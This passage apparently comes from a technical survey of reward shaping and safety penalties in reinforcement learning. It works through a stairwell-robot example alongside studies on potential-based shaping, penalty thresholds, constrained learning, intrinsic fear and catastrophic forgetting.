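Müller and Kudenko mainly proposed adding the same constant to every potential except those of final states. This does not change which states the designer prefers, but it can change how quickly the agent learns. After one try, an action looks promising only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. If the agent loses 1 point at every step, even a step in the right direction may fail this test. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potentials raises the reward for every ordinary step by b, and the designer can choose b to cancel the mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimate.

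They first tried this on a grid with γ = 0.95, using potentials based on the true distance to the goal. When only the goal earned a reward, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched its starting estimates. When every step carried a 1-point penalty, the agent found the goal very quickly in some runs, but in others it learned to return to a spot where an earlier episode had run out of time. With starting estimates of zero, the matching shift lowers every ordinary potential by 20, which adds 20 points to the reward for any ending, including running out of time.

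Two tests with neural networks gave opposite results. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. A shift of b = 1 produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Every positive b tested left its performance close to zero, while zero or negative values helped it learn faster than without shaping.

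The difference probably lies in how the episodes end. With γ = 0.99, as in these tests, b = 1 adds 100 points to the reward for ending an episode. In Mountain Car, the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the goal, whereas in Cart Pole it does so by dropping the pole or leaving the track. A robot beside a stairwell can end its episode by reaching its goal or by falling, so a shift that encourages it to reach the goal also encourages it to fall.

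### Slow learning and large systems

The proof shows that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad potentials can slow learning by any amount, because they can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Wiewiora similarly found that starting estimates that are too low can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

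*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes Laud and DeJong's theoretical analysis of when shaping helps. The analysis is based on the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this horizon short, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the size of the whole environment.

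According to the Brown University slides, bad potentials do limited damage because the best policy stays the same. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a fall could destroy a real robot before it can correct its estimates. If the designer has the wrong map and gives high potentials to the squares beside the real stairwell, the robot will head for them early in training.

Smooth potentials cause a smaller problem. With γ = 0.99, a step from a potential of 10 to one of 10.05 earns 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05, so the agent loses reward for a small improvement. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem with potentials that grow exponentially.

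Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested shaping on a much larger problem, a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. They used three common shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. One version rewarded the robot at every step for being in a good position. The other used the same terms as potentials, so the robot earned extra reward only for improving its position.

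The potentials made learning only slightly faster, but performance changed far less than with direct rewards when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct rewards, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. It ran at 0.639 metres with potentials and scored better on the original rewards. The target height was only the designers' guess, and potentials left the robot freer to depart from it.

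Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discounted formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead and accepted that the proof no longer applied. This is equivalent to keeping the correct shaping and adding a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With their discount factor of 0.99, the added reward is 1% of the potential, which could in principle change the best policy but is much smaller than the full direct reward.

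### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

People find it easier to say "turn left here" than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting such advice into potentials automatically. An adviser gives a reward for each action it approves of, and the agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) for every state-action pair by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward. Once the potential has settled, it equals, on average, minus the advice plus γ times the next potential. The shaping reward is the discounted change in potential, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), so on average it equals the advice.

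Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the proof that this method preserves the best policy. When potentials depend on the action, shaping no longer lowers the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. They showed that the agent therefore has to add the current potentials back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that it need only add the initial potentials, which were zero. Without the correction, the agent in effect learns from the task's reward plus the raw advice, the kind of bonus that made the bicycle go in circles.

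The flaw appeared in a test on a grid of four squares, where an adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never learned the best route, even with more exploration. The corrected method did, but when the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than it did with no advice. This happened because positive advice keeps lowering the potentials of the recommended actions. By the time the agent adds a potential back, that potential has fallen below the value used to calculate earlier bonuses, so good actions look worse than they are.

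Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its usual estimates Q from the task and a separate set Φ from the advice, then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero and the advice has no influence. PIES found the best route on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole.

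The researchers tuned how long the advice lasted to suit its quality. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how long it should last. Near a hazard, PIES has the same limit as other policy-invariant methods. Advice to keep away from the stairs works while the weight is high, but once the weight reaches zero, the robot again compares 15.80 with 12.

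### Shaping a safety cost

Designers can also apply potentials to a separate cost for breaking a safety rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this in side experiments. Its main method trains one policy to earn reward and another to stay safe, and switches to the safe policy when a proposed action looks too risky. The side experiments used a grid world with a rule about what the agent must do after entering certain squares. A small automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows between them, tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule.

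Two methods gave each stage a potential and added the change in potential to the cost. The automated method assigned higher potentials to stages closer to a violation, so the cost rose as the agent approached one. The cycle-based method used the number of steps needed to return to the initial stage, which encouraged the agent to return quickly.

| Learning method | Automated potentials | Cycle-based potentials |
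|---|---|---|
| RECREG, without a model of the environment | Slightly unstable, settled on a worse policy | More stable, reached the best policy |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty weight | Collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward | Improved both safety and reward |

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, so the agent that earned nothing had probably failed to learn the best policy for its shaped rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli attributed this to the difficulty of balancing reward against a weighted penalty, where small changes in the cost can upset the result. Their standard weight for this grid was 10, which would also multiply the shaping terms by 10.

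The success of the cycle-based version is not clear evidence for the theory either. The proof requires finite potentials, but this version's definition gives an infinite potential to stages in which the agent has already broken the rule. Taken literally, the definition would impose an infinite penalty for breaking the rule, and the agent would never recover the lost reward.

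## How large a penalty for a hazard has to be

Potential-based shaping leaves the stairwell robot on the short route, because the robot gets back whatever it loses near the edge. It never gets back a plain penalty for falling, so a plain penalty can change which route is best. Suppose the designer subtracts P points for every fall. On the short route, the robot earns 16 if it arrives and −4 − P if it falls. With one fall in every 100 crossings, the average is

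0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × (−4 − P) = 15.80 − 0.01P

The long route earns 12, so it is better only when 0.01P is more than 3.80. P must therefore exceed 380, which is 19 times the reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 100 lowers the short route's average only to 14.80, so the robot still takes that route.

If the robot falls once in 10,000 crossings, the short route averages 15.998 − 0.0001P, and the penalty P must exceed 39,980. For any fall probability p, the penalty must exceed 4/p − 20, where 4 is the number of steps the short route saves, so rarer falls require larger penalties.

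### Rare accidents and noisy returns

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) makes the same argument about a car learning to overtake. Suppose a trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking goes, and a trip with an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, the penalty lowers the average return by pr. When pr is tiny, the car may get a higher average return by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer needs an r much larger than 1/p. The paper's target probability is about one in a billion, so r would have to be far more than a billion.

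Such a penalty makes the returns very noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance of a return from the mean. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that it is at least roughly pr², which is more than r once r exceeds 1/p. For the stairwell robot on the short route, with the penalty exactly at its threshold, the figures are:

| Chance of a fall | Threshold penalty | Average number of crossings to the first fall | Variance of the return |
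|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 380 | 100 | 1,584 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39,980 | 10,000 | 159,984 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,999,980 | 1,000,000 | 15,999,984 |

Averaging over N crossings divides the variance by N, so the robot needs about 1,600 crossings in the first case and 160,000 in the second to estimate the short route's value with a typical error of 1 point. A much larger error would hide the difference between the two routes, which is only 4 points, not counting falls.

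A common remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, before updating the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that this would not solve the problem, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They also pointed out that if each trip has probability p of an accident, a learner needs about 1/p trips on average to see one.

They proposed to take safety out of the learned part altogether. The learned policy chooses only what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then looks for the path that best fits these desires, subject to the hard constraints that the path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

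They tried this on a double merge, where cars from two roads have to cross into each other's lanes, but described the result as a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software. The design avoids the huge penalty, but it depends on someone writing the right constraints and on the planner correctly predicting where the other cars will go.

*Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) combines a hard filter with penalties. The robot's policy picks one of the eight neighbouring squares on a map, or stays put. If the chosen move would hit something, the filter replaces it with the possible move closest in direction, and the agent receives a penalty. The penalty only has to teach the policy to propose fewer bad moves. An untrained policy proposes many of them, so the agent gets this feedback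 often, without colliding.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, any penalty above a finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe. Each of those policies also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. This seems to contradict the discussion above.

Their conditions concern what they call viable states, from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a shelf is not broken yet, but nothing it does can save it, so its state is no longer viable. The theorem requires that:

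- each action in each state always has the same result;
- the agent starts in a viable state;
- once the agent leaves the viable states, it fails within a fixed number of steps, T.

The rewards must also be bounded, and γ must be below 1. The proof compares the best that a doomed agent can do with the worst that a safe one might face. In discrete time, the penalty is large enough if it exceeds

P* = [ G + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

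Here G is an upper limit on the reward a doomed agent can collect before it fails. r_out is the highest reward for a step that leaves the agent doomed, and r_in is the lowest reward for a step that keeps it viable. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

The formula divides by γᵀ because the penalty arrives up to T steps late and the agent discounts it. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the bracket by about 2.9, and a delay of 50 steps by about 194. Massiani and colleagues therefore advised designers to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain. For the robot on the shelf, that means a penalty as it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the floor. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cars, and derives a sufficient penalty by assuming that a violation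 follows within a fixed number of steps after an unsafe course of events begins.

Bonuses can raise the minimum penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only the exact target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target height, whatever the satellite's speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect the bonus on its way past. When they subtracted reward for high speeds instead, the minimum penalty was 136.

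The two results are compatible because only one of them assumes that every action has a fixed result. Under that assumption, a policy's accident probability is either 0 or 1, so the 1/p in Shalev-Shwartz's argument never grows. If the short route led to a fall every time, the stairwell formula would give 4 − 20 = −16, and the robot would need no penalty. The stairwell threshold is finite for any particular p above zero, but it has no upper limit as p shrinks, so no single penalty works for every possible stairwell.

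Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for tasks that involve chance and end when the agent enters a hazard. They call a policy safe if it makes that outcome as unlikely as possible. Their theorem says that the agent will choose such a policy if the reward for entering a hazard is below

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, and D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to the chance of a safe ending, measured from the state where that difference is largest. C is 1 when actions have fixed results and shrinks as the results become more random. The required penalty grows like 1/C.

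If the stairwell robot can choose only between its two routes, C is 0.01 and D is 8, so the formula gives −20 × 8/0.01 = −16,000. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their value as the exact threshold, but a penalty just above 380 is enough here. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

They also had the agent calculate the penalty as it learned, by subtracting its highest value estimate from its lowest. This version leaves out C, which is hard to estimate. In a small grid with lava, the agent learned larger penalties as its moves became more random. But the stairwell robot's estimates would run from about −1 to 19, giving a penalty of about 20, and it would keep taking the short route.

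Massiani and colleagues expected their theorem to extend to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever happens, as the long route does. They left open whether it holds for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also alters the estimates for others.

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such an agent entirely safe, because it gives every action some probability. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the agent's most likely action is always safe. The reward for randomness can also keep an agent away from hazards, because the agent has fewer safe actions to choose from near them. In their experiments, the agent stayed further from a cliff as that reward grew, which made its trip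 longer.

### Driving rewards that accept crashes

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars to see how researchers had set their penalties. They examined 10 closely, often with help from the original researchers. They used eight checks, most of which a designer can make without training anything. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

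| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, without a guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse |
| 3. Wrong appetite for risk | An acceptable accident rate far from what people would accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages, such as circling to collect a bonus |
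| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward, such as passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same damage |
| 7. Trial and error | Numbers adjusted until the agent behaved well |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the discount factor, the time step or when an episode ends |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return, which usually gives the learner an incentive to start a drive that is certain to end in a collision.

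The third check is useful even when a reward passes the second. It is to calculate the success rate at which driving is worth as much as staying parked. Suppose a successful trip of 10 kilometres earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −90. Driving breaks even when 9 trips in 10 succeed. At that rate, the car completes 9 full trips and one half trip per crash, or 95 kilometres.

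Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they thought real-world standards were inappropriate for it. Their calculation left out discounting, which nearly all the original projects used in training.

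The stairwell robot's original reward has the same weakness. If refusing to set out earns 0, the reward passes the second check, because a fall on the short route earns −4. But the expected return on the short route, 16 − 20p, stays above zero until p reaches 0.8, so the robot would set out even if it fell on three crossings out of four.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Researchers on eight of the closely examined projects described their design process, and all eight projects had adjusted the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues objected that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. An agent that trains for longer may learn that crashing increases its total reward.

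### Penalties that stop the agent moving

A designer can safely choose an enormous penalty when a completely safe policy exists, as it does in Massiani and colleagues' theorem. But if every move carries some risk, such a penalty may make staying still the agent's best choice.

Suppose the robot also falls on the last step of the long route in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and it can refuse the trip for a return of 0. The long route's expected return is then 11.998 − 0.0001P. The long route is the best option when P is between about 384 and 119,980. Below that range the short route is better, and above it refusing is better. If the long route's risk were 1 in 200, the range would shrink to between 780 and 2,380.

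The range also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose an untrained robot falls on 1 in 10 crossings by either route. The short route is then worth 14 − 0.1P and the long route 10 − 0.1P, so refusing the trip is the robot's best choice once the penalty exceeds 140. A penalty of 400 would suit the trained robot, but the untrained one would stop trying and never learn to cross well enough to make the trip worthwhile.

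Knox and colleagues thought designers could overcome this objection to heavy collision penalties. They suggested starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The second method gives the agent little reason to avoid accidents early in training, so it is better suited to a simulator than to real roads.

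Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model to avoid harmful answers. *BSO* (2026) varied the safety penalty from 5 to 50 for a model with half a billion parameters. Low penalties left the model helpful but barely reduced harmful answers. At 40 and above, it avoided too many risky topics, and the extra caution did not reduce harmful answers further.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

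Constrained learning lets the designer state an acceptable amount of harm instead of a penalty. The agent receives a separate cost, such as 1 for each fall, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The standard method turns this back into a penalty. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step and λ (lambda) is a number called the multiplier. From time to time, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

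λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. If the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for each violation. If the agent stays below the limit, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of breaking the constraint.

For the stairwell robot, suppose the limit is one fall per 1,000 crossings, so d = 0.001. Suppose also that λ starts at zero, η is 1,000, and the robot finds the best route for the current λ before each update. On the short route, J_c is 0.01, so each update adds 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 to λ. The robot changes to the long route only after 43 updates, when λ reaches 387. If each round of training takes 100 crossings, the robot will on average have fallen 43 times by then.

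The robot never falls on the long route, so λ drops by 1 in every round there. Once λ is below 380, the robot takes the short route for a round, which raises λ by 9 and sends the robot back to the long route. It ends up taking the short route in about one round in ten. Its average is then one fall per 1,000 crossings, as the designer asked, but during the short-route rounds it falls at ten times that rate.

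No fixed penalty would do better at meeting that limit exactly. Below 380 the robot always takes the short route, and above 380 it always takes the long one. At 380 the two routes are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including mixtures that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues used a similar example to argue that a penalty alone works poorly when the designer allows some risk.

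The limit also permits violations because it applies to an average. A robot that just meets a limit of one fall per 1,000 crossings has about a 63% chance of falling at least once in its next 1,000. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered the remaining probability of unsafe states unacceptable for cars, so in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* they added short-term constraints to the long-term one.

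Setting d to zero does not solve the problem during training, because λ still rises only after a violation. And if even the best route carries a small risk, J_c stays above zero and λ keeps rising until the robot stops moving.

In practice, agents may also fail to meet a limit of zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Both algorithms still failed fairly often, taking short, risky trips that earned a lot of reward. An agent that used the self-estimated penalty failed far less often but earned less reward.

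Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers who want a limit to hold at every step can treat any violation as a final failure with a heavy penalty. The designers still have to decide how heavy the penalty should be.

### Penalties for coming too close

All these penalties arrive only when the agent has already done harm. A distance-based penalty begins earlier, when the agent comes within a set margin of an obstacle. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used one to train a robot arm to adapt a movement that a person had demonstrated. At each step, the arm receives

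r = −β Σ 1[d(xᵢ) < d_min] / (d(xᵢ) + ε)

The sum runs over sample points xᵢ on the tool at the end of the arm, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle. The bracketed term is 1 if that distance is below the margin d_min and 0 otherwise. The factor β scales the penalty, and the small constant ε keeps it finite at contact. With β = 1, a margin of 10 centimetres and ε = 0.01 metres, the penalty for a single point is 0 at 11 centimetres, 20 at 4 centimetres, 50 at 1 centimetre and 100 at contact.

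The penalty rises steeply near contact, which gives the agent a stronger reason to turn away than a linear increase would. Unlike a potential, it returns no reward when the arm moves away, so it can change the best policy. The arm also receives a smaller bonus for moving in a direction that increases its clearance.

In one task, the arm had to push a moving cube to a goal without hitting another moving cube. In the other, it had to hook one of two bars off a moving conveyor belt. The full method also steered the policy towards a set of positions known to be safe. Haque and colleagues ran each version 100 times per task in simulation and tried the bar task 10 times on a real arm.

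| Version | Cube task, simulated | Bar task, simulated | Bar task, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% success, 5% collisions | 98% success, 1% collisions | 90% success, 10% collisions |
| Without distance rewards | 79% success, 12% collisions | 90% success, 7% collisions | 60% success, 30% collisions |
| Older method based on 20 demonstrations | 5% success, 3% collisions | 11% success, 8% collisions | 0% success, 20% collisions |

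The distance rewards reduced collisions and helped the arm finish its task. The older method was too cautious. It learned to avoid collision penalties by keeping away from crowded areas, so on the real arm it never removed a bar, and it still collided twice in 10 attempts.

Haque and colleagues state that their distance rewards "do not provide formal safety guarantees". The reward for finishing the task can outweigh the penalty, so a policy can still learn to make some contact. The penalty also relies on accurate distances, and their method does not account for sensor noise. If the sensors overestimate the distance to an obstacle by more than the margin, the arm can touch it without incurring a distance penalty.

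## Forgotten hazards and learned danger signals

A penalty for falling can teach the stairwell robot to avoid the edge, but the robot may later forget to. In a table of estimates, the entry for stepping off the edge keeps its low value until the robot tries that step again. Most current agents instead use a neural network, which calculates all the estimates from shared parameters, so updating the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

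A deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, stores its recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches of them. When the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 steps and an untrained robot falls once every 50 steps. The full buffer contains 200 falls, and about half of all batches of 32 steps include at least one. After the robot learns to avoid the edge, 10,000 safe steps push every fall out of the buffer. The estimate for stepping off the edge then drifts along with the estimates for nearby squares.

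Zachary Lipton and colleagues (2016, revised 2018) built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to the position. Going past either end kills the player. A good player goes left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the ends, but with more training it ended up always moving right.

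While the agent stays away from the edge, all its recent data come from places where higher is better, and the network wrongly extends that trend past the edge. With γ = 0.99, the correct value of staying at a height of 0.9 forever is 90, while the correct value of stepping off the top is about 1.

A larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty is recorded in the examples that the agent has lost. Even a million-point penalty for falling has no effect on training if no batch contains a fall. Forgetting probably also explains why an agent in *Trial without Error* (2017) kept causing catastrophes despite large penalties.

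A heavy penalty can do harm even while the data still includes falls, because the network may generalize the penalty to safe states. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN on small grid islands, where stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The agent came to estimate a low value for every state and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It learned to reach the goal when its input also included each square's distance from the water.

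### The intrinsic fear algorithm

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the lesson in a second network. The designer supplies a test that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm copies the last k_r states before it into a danger buffer. The number k_r is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer.
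2. After every step, a classifier F trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. It learns to output 1 for dangerous states and 0 for safe ones.
3. The Q-network trains on its ordinary replay buffer, but with a changed learning target.

For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The update moves Q(s, a) towards y. The first two terms of y are the ordinary Q-learning target. F(s′) is the classifier's output for the new state, between 0 and 1. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. It rises from zero during an initial period and then, unlike the multiplier in constrained learning, stays fixed. If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

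Half of every classifier batch comes from the danger buffer, so the classifier keeps training on dangerous states long after the agent has stopped visiting them. The Q-network may still lose its own examples of falls, but its target includes the fear penalty for any step that approaches the edge.

That also makes the penalty far more frequent than a penalty for falling. Suppose the stairwell robot crosses 100 times by the short route and falls once, the fear radius is 1, and states from successful crossings go into the safe buffer. The danger buffer then contains only the square at the edge, which also makes up about a quarter of the safe buffer. Each training batch is half danger states and half safe states, so a well-trained classifier outputs about 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for that square, although the real chance of a fall from there is 0.01. The robot is penalized 0.8λ on every short crossing,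 so a fear factor of 5 is enough to make it take the long route, whereas a plain penalty for falling had to exceed 380.

The 0.8 is therefore a warning level and not a usable estimate of risk. Unlike potential-based shaping, intrinsic fear can also change which policy is best.

### How much reward fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the reward an agent gives up under the fear penalty. The proof assumes that the classifier perfectly identifies the danger zone, which is the set of states within the fear radius of a catastrophe. If an optimal policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time there, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average return.

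The argument is short if J(π) stands for a policy's average reward per step and D(π) for the fraction of its steps in the danger zone. With fear, a policy is worth J(π) − λD(π). Let π* be the original optimal policy and π̃ the best policy with fear. Then

J(π̃) ≥ J(π̃) − λD(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The middle step holds because π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward.

The limit is useful only if ε is small. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40, and no turn earns more than 1 point, so the limit guarantees nothing if the optimal policy spends 1 turn in 40 or more near the edge. The game rewards height, so the best policy may go fairly close to the edge.

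The stairwell robot violates the assumption because its optimal policy visits the edge on every crossing, which accounts for a quarter of its steps. The same argument applied to whole crossings allows a loss of up to λ points per crossing. With λ = 5, the robot loses 3.80 points by taking the long route, which is within the limit but nearly a quarter of its return. The designer may gladly accept this loss, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

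Lipton and colleagues' motivating examples don't fit the assumption well either. One is a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, though going slightly closer than the best shave would be disastrous. The other is a vehicle that earns more for going faster. In both tasks, the highest reward lies next to the hazard. The theorem fits better where the best policy already stays well clear of the hazard and the agent only needs help remembering the danger.

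Another result allows for errors in the classifier. With N training examples, its average error is at most 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N, where V measures how flexible the classifier is and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Even for a simple classifier with V = 10 and δ = 0.05, this limit falls below 1 only after more than 41,000 examples, so it guarantees nothing early in training. The examples also come from states that an earlier policy visited, and the proof includes an extra error term whenever the policy changes.

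### Five test games

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear. In the three Atari games, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Going past either end of the hill | 5 | Every agent stopped dying within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the track | 20 | Far better than the ordinary DQN |
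| Seaquest | Hitting a fish or running out of oxygen | 5 | Much higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | Hitting an asteroid | 5 | Clearly better than the ordinary DQN |
| Freeway | Being hit by a car | 5 | Learned to cross, while the ordinary DQN earned nothing |

The fear factor was 40 in Adventure Seeker and 0.5 in the Atari games. The networks for both toy games had a single hidden layer of 128 units.

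Cart-Pole showed why the fear radius matters. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the classifier predicted danger only in the last 5 moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which marked states as mildly dangerous while the agent still had time to act. Massiani and colleagues' advice to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain would not have been enough here, because the agent needed a warning before it reached that state.

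The Seaquest result most limits the case for intrinsic fear as a safety method, because the agent scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspected that it had found policies that accept deaths in exchange for more reward. This is plausible given their settings. With a factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, the fear penalty adds up to about 3 points per death, so a risky approach is still worthwhile whenever it earns more than that. In Freeway, too, the agent gained more in learning speed than in safety. An agent that explored at random never reached the far side within the time limit, and the fear penalty gave it something to learn from before its first success.

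Lipton and colleagues also tried training the Q-network more often on stored catastrophes, which should have kept those examples in the training data, but this did no better than an ordinary DQN. The result complicates the explanation based on forgetting. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone as well as a memory of the catastrophes. Training on a stored fall corrects only the estimate for the last step, whereas the classifier marks the steps leading up to the fall.

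Intrinsic fear requires a person or program to recognise each catastrophe after it happens, which Lipton and colleagues regarded as only a small amount of prior knowledge. It also requires some catastrophes to happen, because the danger buffer is empty until the first one. Even then, the classifier's only examples of danger are the few states that led up to it. A simulated player can die repeatedly while the classifier learns, but a real robot that falls down a stairwell it cannot escape gets no further attempts.

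### Forgetting in current methods

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) still detected forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reports that agents forget even within a single task and that a large replay buffer largely hides this.

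An experiment with simulated parking shows what happens when the buffer runs out. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They compared three algorithms:

- PPO, a widely used method that learns from its latest experience and then discards it;
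- soft actor-critic, which had a replay buffer of 1 million steps;
- Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it.

PPO and Drama lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after training moved on to the next angle. Soft actor-critic kept it until about step 1.25 million, when only a quarter of its replay buffer came from perpendicular parking. By step 1.5 million, none did. When training mixed the four tasks throughout, all three algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task separately. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, and the forgetting came from the change in training data.

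The parking experiment counted successes without separating crashes from other failures, so it measured parking skill rather than hazard avoidance. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested safety directly in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one task, a simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping over a coffee mug.

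The methods included constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected safety cost at each update, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects old skills by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for them. The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, combined EWC with a reward penalty of 5 times the safety cost.

| Method | Running robot: forgetting | Running robot: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
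|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

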